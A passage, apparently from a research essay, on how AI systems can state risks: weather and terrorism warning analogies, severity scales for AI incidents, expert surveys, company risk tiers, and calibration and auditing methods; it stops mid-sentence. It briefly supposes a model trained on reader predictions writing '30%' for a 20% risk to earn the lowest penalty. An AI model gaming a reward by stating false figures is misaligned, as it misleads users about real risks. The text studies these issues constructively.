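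The answer can also become false by changing what the user does. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of harm if she carries on and a 3% chance if she takes a precaution, which she will do only if she hears a figure of 10% or more. If the chatbot replies "30%", she takes the precaution and her risk falls to 3%, but if it replies "3%", she doesn't and her risk stays at 30%. No single number is true once she has heard it. The chatbot can avoid this by giving both numbers, "30% if you carry on and 3% if you take the precaution", which remain true whatever she decides.

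The same effect distorts any later count. If 80% of users take a precaution that prevents 90% of the harm, a likelihood of 30% leads to harm in

30% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 8.4%

of cases. An evaluator who didn't know about the precautions would conclude that the system had exaggerated the risk more than threefold. This happens with terrorism too. Shapiro and Cohen point out that people can see the storm they were warned about, but a successful terrorism alert may lead to nothing happening, which teaches the public nothing about its accuracy.

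Lastly, an AI system may be a source of the harm it rates, whereas a weather service doesn't cause storms. An agent can delete a user's files, for example. The company that would have to warn about dependence may earn more when people use its chatbot more, which gives it a reason to understate the risk. With medical questions, it may prefer to overstate the risk to avoid blame. Suspicion of such motives can make people distrust warnings even when nobody has distorted them. President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 3% after increases in the terrorism alert level, and the public stopped trusting the alerts without needing proof that this was their purpose.

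Exaggerating a risk can undermine trust even when the intention is good. Cen and colleagues imagine a medical tool that raises a patient's risk score from 0.7 to 0.9 because her doctor tends to avoid surgery. The change might lead to a better decision, but the patient would be misinformed, and a doctor who discovered it might stop trusting the scores.

Unlike a weather forecaster, an AI system that would cause a harm can often prevent it instead of warning about it. If an agent can back up files before deleting them, it has little reason to tell the user that the deletion is "high risk" and leave the decision to her.

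### Weather services also have to guess

It would be unfair to hold AI systems to conditions that weather services don't fully meet themselves. Forecasters who issue impact-based warnings also use judgement to choose a warning level and to check it afterwards. How people respond to a warning affects the damage a storm does, though not its wind. And when a flood is worse than any on record, forecasters have no equally severe past case to compare it with.

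*Colors of incompetency at homeland security* quotes David Schanzer, who co-wrote a report on homeland security, contrasting terrorism with forest fires. He thinks officials can easily determine fire risk by calculating how dry the brush is. But dry brush shows how easily a fire would spread, and people start many fires, some of them on purpose. Specific warnings about terrorism are also sometimes possible. Israel issued 578 in 2005, according to Shapiro and Cohen.

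Rare weather differs from rare AI harms mainly in how much practice forecasters get on ordinary cases. A forecaster who has never seen 300 mm of rain fall on Sydney in a day uses a model that has been tested on thousands of other days, wet and dry, all governed by the same physics. Ordinary side effects and deletions could give an AI system similar practice. For dependence, ordinary cases exist but nobody agrees on how to score them, and for misuse, hardly anyone learns how the ordinary cases turned out.

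### What to keep from a storm warning

A warning can name the event, the time and the action to take without data on frequency, so these conventions can still be used where a likelihood can't be stated. They also cover most of what the experts Yim consulted wanted in a public warning: the nature of the threat, when and where it is likely, over what period, and what to do.

A chatbot could apply them to a user who has mentioned staying in to talk to it by replying, "You've skipped seeing your friends twice this week to talk to me. Could you arrange one evening with them before Sunday? If you're still cancelling in two weeks, I'd talk to someone you trust about it." The user then knows which behaviour is the problem, what to try and when to think about it again. The reply gives no likelihood, because nobody has a good estimate, and no colour-coded level. The two-week limit serves the same purpose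 as the end date in the newer terrorism alerts, since a warning without one can stay at yellow for years.

The chatbot can add a likelihood and its reference class to a warning about a drug. The agent can list the 400 files and say how long it will keep the copy.

A single colour or level is the weather-warning convention that works worst for open-ended AI harms. Even a yellow weather warning is hard to act on without its details, and with an open-ended harm there may be no details to give. A level also sets one threshold for everybody. A public service can hardly avoid this, but a chatbot can ask the user how burdensome a precaution would be for her.

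Levels may still be useful inside an organisation, as they were for police forces that had a plan for each colour. A company could require its agents to get a person's approval before any "red" action and to save a copy before any "amber" one. Each colour would then trigger a fixed procedure, so the user would not have to interpret it.

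## Can the severity of AI harms be put on a defined scale?

A company that requires a person's approval for every "red" action has to decide how bad a harm must be to count as red. Some harms have a natural unit, such as deaths or dollars, and a scale can divide these into levels that anyone can check. Humiliation and the decline of a free press have no such unit, so a scale can only describe them in words. The scales proposed for AI harms are meant to cover both, but they are far better for comparing harms of the same kind than harms of different kinds.

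### What "severe" means for deaths, money and data

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has classified 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI systems from experts and the public, according to the tracker's *How is AI harming us?* A language model rates the severity of 13 kinds of harm in each incident, on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. Ten of the kinds come from CSET, whose *Adding structure to AI Harm* listed severity only as a future feature. The tracker's makers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

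MIT FutureTech, a research group, published criteria for the ten original kinds when it adapted the scale for a survey of experts. Here are four of them, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
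| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

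A data breach that affects two million people and a disaster that kills 900,000 are both rated "severe", while election interference and one person's badly broken leg are both rated "minor". Mylius (2025), who built the original rating tool, intended the levels for comparing harms of the same kind, such as one privacy breach with another. He doesn't claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that a level means the same for different kinds of harm. A report that an AI system caused "severe harm" therefore means very little unless it also names the kind of harm.

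Comparing financial losses with casualties on this scale means using exchange rates that nobody seems to have chosen. The "severe" level starts at $100 million or about 100 casualties, which is $1 million per casualty. The "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion or a million deaths, which is $100,000 per death. The first version of the survey put a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) raised that threshold after pilot testers said it was too low. They left the top of the "severe" level unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between the two levels.

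Other scales define the same words differently. An older scale on the AI Incident Database calls a harm "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. One death would be "severe" on that scale but only "substantial" on the MIT scale, and a near miss would get the same rating as a death. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual from potential harm, with three tiers for harm that has happened (incident, serious incident and disaster) and two for harm that could happen (hazard and serious hazard).

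### Do raters agree on the level?

The model in Mylius's tool first summarised the incident reports and listed the harms. It then rated each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. Spot-checks in 2025 suggested that roughly 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's, and a few were further off. The model and the human differed more often on harms described in words than on harms with a number.

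An error of one level is large on this scale. If the model rates a $50 million loss as "severe" instead of "substantial", it puts the loss in a range that goes up to $10 billion.

The tracker's makers now say that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but they have not yet published the article with the evidence. Even if they are right, the ratings may not be very reliable, because human raters often disagree. Vei and colleagues cite a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often rated the same incident differently because the reports left out so much information. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, coders reached acceptable agreement on the kind of harm but only moderate agreement on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

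*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) does report agreement figures for a different rating tool, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, the model's average agreement with people was 0.69, while people averaged 0.56 with each other. Each average comes from at most six pairs of raters, which is too few to show that the model is as good as a person, but the figures do show that human agreement can be a modest standard.

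### What a list of incidents leaves out

The tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. It also seems to miss environmental damage this way. An earlier version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* reported that only one incident had scored above "negligible" for environmental harm. Yet the experts in the MIT survey estimated a 12% probability that AI would cause catastrophic environmental harm by 2030, even if companies and governments took sensible precautions.

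The two results are compatible, because nobody would report a data centre's electricity use as an incident. But only 34 of the experts counted environmental harm among their fields, so the 12% is one of the survey's less reliable figures.

### A hundred points over five levels

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked or published on AI risk. For each of 24 risks, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels of harm to show how likely each was by 2030. Experts did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming new precautions that were "pragmatic" and cost-effective.

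The study used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The brackets give 95% intervals for the average.

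| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

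Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With precautions, five were still above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The average severity hides most of the differences. False information is only 0.05 points below dangerous capabilities, but the experts thought it nearly nine percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* shows how the group calculates the average. The group multiplies the points at each level by that level's number, from 1 to 5, and divides the total by 100. If an expert gives 20 points to "negligible", 30 each to "minor" and "substantial", 15 to "severe" and 5 to "catastrophic", the average is

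(20 + 60 + 90 + 60 + 25) / 100 = 2.55.

Averaging the levels treats every step on the scale as equally large. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm averages 3, and so does one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. But the first means a loss of at most $100 million, while the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion. The average also combines how likely each level is with how bad it is, so it doesn't measure severity alone.

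The probabilities of catastrophe are more informative, but they don't show what kind of catastrophe the experts expected. The experts were told to use the highest level that any kind of harm would reach, which requires the levels to be comparable across kinds of harm. An expert who gave 20 points to "catastrophic" may have pictured a million deaths or a series of cyberattacks costing $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

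It is also unclear whether to add up damage over five years. One expert thought that bias in hiring, insurance and lending was sure to cost more than $2 billion a year. One year of that is "severe", but the five-year total is more than $10 billion, which falls in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". Another expert asked whether to count all the harm from a biased medical test or only the harm beyond what the likely alternative would cause.

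Experts disagreed most about how many points to give "catastrophic", especially for risks with no track record, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Their average severities were mostly close to "substantial". The intervals in the table show only how uncertain the panel's average is, and individual experts' answers varied much more widely.

Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists have tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the lower estimates don't show that the experts were wrong.

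The 18 probabilities can't be combined into one either, because the survey didn't measure how the outcomes are related. If each probability were exactly 10% and all the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The chance could be as low as the largest of the 18 survey figures, about 21%, if the same event would count under every heading. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated.

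Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* both reported the 10% figure and the thresholds for deaths and losses that define a catastrophe. However, the IDM article's opening sentence called the danger "a very real risk", which gives no range.

### Ten incidents that test the levels

A severity scale matters more when a level triggers a response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. The first two are that AI was a cause and that the incident isn't in an excluded field, such as military use. Under the third, a few dangers are escalated at once, before anyone is hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a developer losing control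 of its system. The other five are about whether the incident belongs to a pattern, whether the harm is "severe" or "catastrophic", whether it is spreading across borders, whether it is irreversible abroad, and whether the incident was a revealing near miss.

Of ten incidents assessed against these criteria, five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used an AI coding tool. Two led to a lower-level alert, including an exposed database of 1.5 million access tokens, where the actual harm was at level 2 or 3 but could have reached 4 or 5. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

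Manipulation and psychological harm were the hardest to rate. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In another, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither case reached level 4 in any category, although regulators treated the harm as severe. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores, so a case with three level-3 harms is still rated level 3.

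Gomez and colleagues nevertheless escalated both cases by grouping the individual events and judging the group as a whole. This seems inconsistent with their finding that neither case met the written criteria for level 4. They presumably judged the total to be severe even though no definition classified it that way. That may well be the right decision, but another assessor using the same definitions could have decided not to escalate.

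The MIT tracker now has a category for psychological harm, which should help with cases like the second. But it still rates one incident at a time and wouldn't combine level-3 harms across categories. Gomez and colleagues also want the rating to depend on who is affected, since a fake sexual image of a child is worse than one of an adult, and a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis.

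Ten incidents can show that a scale has gaps, but not how often those gaps matter. The team also chose the incidents and wrote the criteria it tested. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* suggests agreeing on measurable signs of such harms before the next incident, even if the first attempt is imperfect.

### What number is behind "red"?

Some scales combine severity with likelihood in one rating, as a weather warning does. Astronomers use the Torino scale to rate the danger of an asteroid from 0 to 10, based on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release. A rating of 3, for example, means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Asteroids suit this kind of scale because astronomers can calculate their paths and estimate their sizes.

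Turchin and Denkenberger's *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* proposed a similar scale for threats to civilisation, with six colours from white to purple. Asteroids are green; natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming are yellow; nuclear war and synthetic biology are orange; and AI is red.

If the probability of a disaster over the next 100 years is known, it determines the colour. Turchin and Denkenberger think that the probability for AI isn't known, so they chose red according to how much prevention they think AI requires. Someone who sees green for asteroids and red for AI could easily assume that both colours come from probabilities.

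They defend this by arguing that the right amount of prevention often depends very little on the exact probability. This is true of some decisions, such as whether an agent should keep a copy of the files it deletes. But governments also have to decide how much to spend. If a disaster would cause a million units of loss, the expected loss is 1,000 at a likelihood of 0.1% and 100,000 at 10%, so the higher figure could justify a hundred times the budget. A minister could learn from a "red" rating only that two researchers thought AI needed a lot of prevention.

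A colour rating also needs a defined event. A commenter on the post that rated global warming yellow objected that some form of warming seemed pretty likely to cause problems within the century, and suggested a label such as "severe climate change". Whether yellow is too low depends on whether the rating covers any warming that causes problems or only severe warming.

### "High", "Critical" and "very low"

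AI developers publish risk levels for their own models, but the levels don't describe the same thing at every company. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" are thresholds for what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a "Critical" one could open up new routes. The policy defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't give a likelihood for either threshold.

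On the MIT scale, thousands of deaths are "severe" and a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars is "catastrophic", so OpenAI's definition, which includes both, covers two levels of that scale. "Critical" is also the top level of harm on the older scale in the AI Incident Database. A reader who knows the older scale might think a "Critical" model had already killed people.

OpenAI's levels are closer to hazard than to risk, as cancer researchers use those words. A "Critical" model that only a few testers can use may be less likely to harm the public than a "High" model that anyone can use. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) notes that capability tests are relatively simple to run but can miss some of what a model can do. It calls for risk levels to account for who will use the model and what defences exist.

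In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. It isn't clear whether Anthropic ties either rating to a numerical range. If it doesn't, readers can tell that the assessment got worse, but not whether the risk rose by half or tenfold. They also can't tell whether the change was in the likelihood of a harm, its severity or the company's confidence in its estimate.

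### Numbers or described tiers?

Caputo and colleagues, drawing on a meeting of experts at Oxford, argue for using numbers to define tiers of AI risk. They want each tier to specify in advance what a company must do when a model reaches it. In one of their examples, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use such estimates, and companies can use them to check how much a safeguard reduces risk.

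Probabilities can also be combined in a way that ratings such as "low" can't. This matters because the public bears the risk from every company at once. If five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident this year, the chance of at least one accident is about 4.9%.

Vei and colleagues object that numerical severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, and argue that ranking harms requires fewer assumptions. Someone can judge that one harm is worse than another without saying how many times worse. The survey's average severity shows what can go wrong when people treat ranks as amounts.

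Caputo and colleagues accept much of this. They think numbers suit cyberattacks, where past attacks are on record and small harms will probably come before large ones. For damage to fundamental rights or public information, they recommend tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and a partial occurrence as a lower one. If even that is impossible, they would use capabilities instead. Scenarios make it clear what a tier refers to, but someone still has to judge how much of the scenario has come true.

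Numerical tiers can also miss harms if their thresholds are set too high. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. The European Union's rules for technical failures at financial firms have several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or a loss of over €100,000.

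For harms that are always present at a low level, Gomez and colleagues would use a number without rating severity at all. Banks already track their fraud losses and escalate when these exceed an agreed limit. An AI company could do the same with the share of users who show signs of a mental health crisis. If the normal level were 7 in 10,000 users a week, a rise to 10 in 10,000 could trigger a review, even if nobody could say whether the harm was level 3 or level 4. (The trigger is invented.)

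Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured conversations that could seriously weaken a user's control over their own life. These measures overlap, but a rise in one can't be compared with a rise in the other. A limit on increases would also allow a company that started with a high level of harm to stay at that level for years.

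## How could an AI system be made to keep to a defined risk vocabulary?

AI developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and they could include a list of defined risk words in one of these. They also need a way to make the model follow the definitions and a test that shows whether it does, because a model can be given a definition and still use the wrong word.

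### What developers ask for now

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told the model to express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It told the model to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to "avoid quantifying its uncertainty" unless a user or developer asked for numbers. OpenAI did not assign probabilities to these phrases.

That advice was about the model's confidence in its answer. The model could still say that 3 in 100 people will have a stomach bleed. OpenAI recommended round numbers, ranges and words such as "about" for figures the model was unsure of. But a model that learns to avoid percentages for its own confidence could easily start to avoid them for likelihoods too.

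OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking implies that the model should hedge once it is unsure enough, but it doesn't set the threshold, so two developers could follow it and hedge at very different levels of doubt. For example, if a hedge makes a right answer 1 point less useful and a wrong answer 9 points less harmful, the model should hedge when the chance of being wrong is above 10%. If the hedge makes a wrong answer only 1 point less harmful, the threshold rises to 50%.

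On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, built around five values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance because it thinks the style of an answer should suit each user's preferences, language and culture. The earlier advice against percentages may therefore no longer apply. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should still be transparent about what they do and don't know. Neither news report mentions a numerical definition of any risk word. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one.

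Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a calibrated model as one that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to add "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats that aren't necessary or useful", or to refuse reasonable requests by citing "possible but highly unlikely harms". The document gives no number for "highly unlikely". It treats deliberate vagueness as a breach of honesty when the aim is to avoid controversy or placate someone, which would sometimes rule out saying "that can be risky" when the model has a figure for the risk.

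The constitution comes closest to using numbers when it asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best reply to all of them. It adds that some tasks might be too dangerous to help with even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Anthropic uses this exercise to decide what Claude should help with, but it would work just as well for describing a risk, because the question "how many of these 1,000 people will be harmed?" already contains a reference class.

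Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it accepts that rules make violations easier to identify and make sense when others must be able to predict and evaluate what a model does. Rules seem to make sense for risk words, because a user can't see what the model meant by "rare".

### A word list in the instructions

The simplest method is to list each term and its likelihood range in the instructions that a model reads before each conversation. When a user asks about a risk, the model finds or estimates the likelihood and replies with the term whose range contains it.

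A developer can also use guided decoding, which blocks any output that isn't on the list. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did this in their test of nine models, so nearly every answer was an allowed word. Overall, though, the models didn't reliably use stronger words for higher numbers. Changing the subject, for example from floods to restaurants, affected how well the words matched the numbers. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, improved the match slightly but made the choices much less consistent.

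A word list is still worth trying because a hospital could add one to its chatbot in an afternoon without retraining the model. Both companies let businesses that build on their models change many default behaviours, and OpenAI's 2025 document put its advice on uncertainty at the level that other instructions could override most easily. GPT-5.4's good results suggest that large models can use a list fairly well. However, the lowest likelihood in that experiment was 5%, so it didn't test whether GPT-5.4 would use "rare" correctly for a side effect that one patient in 2,000 gets.

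### A rule outside the model

A more reliable method is to have a program, rather than the model, choose the risk term. For the user with the blood thinner, the program would look up the two medicines in a database and retrieve the harm, the group, the period and the likelihood, such as 30 extra stomach bleeds per 1,000 people in a month. It would then match this 3% to the European band "common" and put "3 in 100" and "common" into the reply. The model would write the rest but could not change the figure or the term. If the database had no figure, the program would insert no term and the model would say that the likelihood isn't known.

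The second step is an ordinary comparison of two numbers, so it gives the same correct result every time. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' models failed at this step even when they had the exact figures.

The rule can't correct a figure that is wrong or that was calculated for people unlike the user. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) describes OPIS, a public tool that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through in-vitro fertilisation. In their feedback, patients most often asked whether the prediction still applied to them given some factor the tool didn't include. OPIS uses British data from 1999 to 2008 and doesn't account for smoking or body mass index, both of which affect fertility. A fixed rule would choose the right word for the average couple in the data, who may be quite unlike the couple using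 the tool.

The database also needs a separate entry for confidence in the estimate. Sivaprasad and Reiter built a simple model of heart disease that put patients into groups and labelled each group. One "low risk" group contained 1,519 people and another contained 19. A rule based only on the label would describe both groups the same way, but even if none of the 19 had developed heart disease, their true likelihood of developing it could have been as high as about 15%.

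Likelihoods near the border between two labels cause a smaller problem. If new data move the estimated likelihood of a side effect from 0.9% to 1.1%, its label changes from "uncommon" to "common", though the estimate has barely changed. A reader who also sees the number can tell how small the change is.

### Training on what readers predict

According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) counts a statement of confidence as calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated predictions of their own.

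A developer can train a model towards this goal in a loop. The model writes a reply, and a reader, who may be a person or a second model, uses it to estimate the probability of some event. The developer then sets the reply's penalty by comparing the estimate with what happened. Training makes replies with low penalties more frequent.

A common penalty is (q − z)², where z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true likelihood is p, the average penalty is

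p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when the reader's q equals p. If the true likelihood is 3% and the reply leads her to say 10%, the average penalty rises by 0.07², or 0.0049.

This penalty works badly for rare harms. A reader who estimates a 0.05% risk as 1% overstates it by a factor of 20, but the error adds only 0.00009 to the penalty. A developer who cares about such errors would need a penalty that responds more to ratios, such as a logarithmic one, and very many cases.

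The method rewards the model for what readers end up believing, so it doesn't depend on readers looking up a definition. But it can reward false statements. Suppose readers cut every stated risk by a third. A model that wrote "30%" for a 20% risk would leave them believing the risk was 20%, and would receive the lowest possible penalty. The developer can prevent this by setting the number and the term with a rule outside the model, and training the model to write only the explanation around them.

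Later work has concentrated on the model's own uncertainty. In 2025 Eikema and colleagues proposed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model to word its answers as decisively as its internal state warrants. One sign of that state is how often the model repeats an answer. The model should express less confidence in an answer it gives in only seven of ten attempts than in one it gives in all ten. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, the tuning improved the models' hedging. But a model can give the same wrong answer ten times, so the method is better at matching a model's wording to its confidence than at making its answers correct. Duan and colleagues cite several other training methods and report that a gap between models' expressed and actual confidence has persisted.

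### Learning what a model's words are worth

Duan and colleagues leave the model as it is and work out what its words mean from its record. Their method, VOCAL, starts by having a model answer quiz questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and medicine, using phrases such as "very likely" to show how sure it is. A program records the phrases and whether each answer was right. It then finds a value between 0 and 1 for each phrase, choosing the values that minimise the average of

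−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c).

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average value of the phrases in that answer. The penalty is large when a wrong answer contains a phrase with a high value. If every answer contained one phrase, the best value for a phrase would be the share of the answers containing it that were right. A phrase that appeared in 50 answers, 35 of them right, would get 0.70.

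Some phrases are too rare to give a stable share, so Duan and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps similar phrases close together:

γ × the sum of W(i, j) × (cᵢ − cⱼ)² over all pairs of phrases.

W measures how similar two phrases are, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. By default, W depends on the three-part sequences that the phrases share. If these are runs of three letters, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of the six runs found in either word, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty would then pull the two opposites together but not the two synonyms. Duan and colleagues set γ at only 0.005, so this probably matters little for common phrases. It may matter more for rare phrases, which the penalty was meant to help.

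The values were judged by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. With values taken from surveys of people, GPT-4o scored 0.41 on school mathematics problems, and VOCAL raised this to about 0.6. In six comparisons with two methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a single answer, VOCAL was best in five, with scores from 0.57 to 0.72. Even at 0.72, a wrong answer ranks above a right one more than a quarter of the time.

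VOCAL's stated confidence differed from the actual share of right answers by about 13 percentage points on average, and by about 3 points after a standard statistical correction. The second figure is good, but a system could have no gap by always stating its overall accuracy, which would not help users decide which answers to trust.

The values for single phrases in the published GPT-4o table appear to be rescaled ranks rather than fitted probabilities. "Absolutely certain" is 1, "almost certain" 0.677, "very likely" 0.355 and "likely" 0. Every value in the table is a multiple of 1/31, to three decimal places, as one would expect if 32 phrases had been ranked and the ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Fitted probabilities would be unlikely to follow this pattern. If so, the 36% quoted earlier for "very likely" is a place in a ranking, and the 0 means that "likely" came last, not that every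 answer containing it was wrong.

VOCAL fits words to correct answers, not to harms, so it can indicate how far to trust an exam answer that GPT-4o calls "very likely", but not how often a side effect with that label occurs. Someone could adapt it by letting z stand for whether the harm happened. If harms that a model called "unlikely" happened 4% of the time, a program could replace the word with "very unlikely", which fits 4% on the climate scale. This would take many statements with known outcomes. GPT-4o's values also worked only partly for other models, so each new model would need its own table.

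When a likelihood has a published source, the rule outside the model looks clearly best. The model's record is more useful for stating how sure the model is of its answer, which a reply also needs to do.

### A test for each term

An auditor can test the result in the same way whichever method a developer chooses. Suppose a term has a published band from a to b, the system used the term n times, and the harm followed in h of those cases. The observed frequency is f = h/n. The miss is a − f if f is below the band, f − b if it is above, and zero if it is inside. The table shows this calculation for three European terms, using invented counts.

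| Term and band | Uses | Harms | Observed frequency | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 1–10% | 2,000 | 240 | 12% | 2 points |
| Uncommon, 0.1–1% | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Rare, 0.01–0.1% | 12,000 | 48 | 0.4% | 0.3 points |

Weighting each miss by how often the system used the term gives

(2,000 × 2 + 6,000 × 0 + 12,000 × 0.3) / 20,000 = 0.38 points.

Both misses are unlikely to be due to chance. If the true likelihood were 10%, about 200 of the 2,000 "common" harms would happen, and more than 227 would be unusual. At most about 12 of the "rare" harms should have happened, but 48 did.

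For small risks it is better to measure a miss as a ratio than in points. The average of 0.38 points makes the misses seem harmless and "common" seem the worse term, but users who relied on "rare" met the harm at least four times as often as they had been told, compared with at least 1.2 times for "common". The weighted average of the ratios (a geometric mean, counting a term inside its band as 1) is about 2.3, and nearly all of it comes from "rare".

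A developer could improve this score by having its model avoid the defined terms. If the same system also gave 30,000 warnings that said only "may cause", an auditor could test just 40% of its warnings. The auditor should therefore publish the share of warnings it could test next to the score, and show overstated and understated risks separately.

One way to test a chatbot's risk terms is to ask it about 500 side effects with known frequencies and check each term against the published figure. This would detect a chatbot that calls a 4% risk "rare", but not whether the published figures hold for its users. Tracking outcomes for 20,000 users would take longer, and users who took precautions would distort the counts.

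The auditor would need to measure separately what readers understood, by showing the replies to new readers and asking how many of 10,000 people like themselves would be harmed. Suppose, with counts that are also invented, that 45 of 300 readers who saw "rare" gave a number inside the band, compared with 210 of 300 who saw "4 in 10,000 (rare)". Adding the number would then have raised the share from 15% to 70%. The auditor could also ask the same readers whether they would take the precaution, to see if the difference affected their decisions.

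Combining the two measurements in one score would be a mistake, because errors can cancel out. If a system called a 10% risk "rare", the risk would be at least a hundred times above the European band for that word. The average lay reader, who takes "rare" to mean about 10%, would still understand it correctly, but a pharmacist using the European definition would greatly underestimate the risk.

### Two warnings rewritten

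Suppose a chatbot tells a patient, "Nausea is common with this medicine, so be careful." With good data, it could say this instead (the figures are invented):

"About 5 in 100 people who take this medicine feel sick in the first month. Your leaflet calls that 'common', which on a leaflet means between 1 and 10 in 100. The nausea is usually mild and over within a week. The figure is less certain at your age because few of the several thousand adults in the trials were over 80. If a week of nausea would be hard for you, your pharmacist can discuss other options before you start."

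The reply gives the number before the risk word and includes the word only because the patient will see it on her leaflet. It covers severity, confidence and advice in separate sentences.

Now suppose a mother asks about sharing an online album of her children, and the chatbot answers, "Posting photos of children is high risk because of AI." No level is justified here. The harm could be a copied photo, a faked one or years of bullying, it could come at any time, and the family might never find out. A better reply would be:

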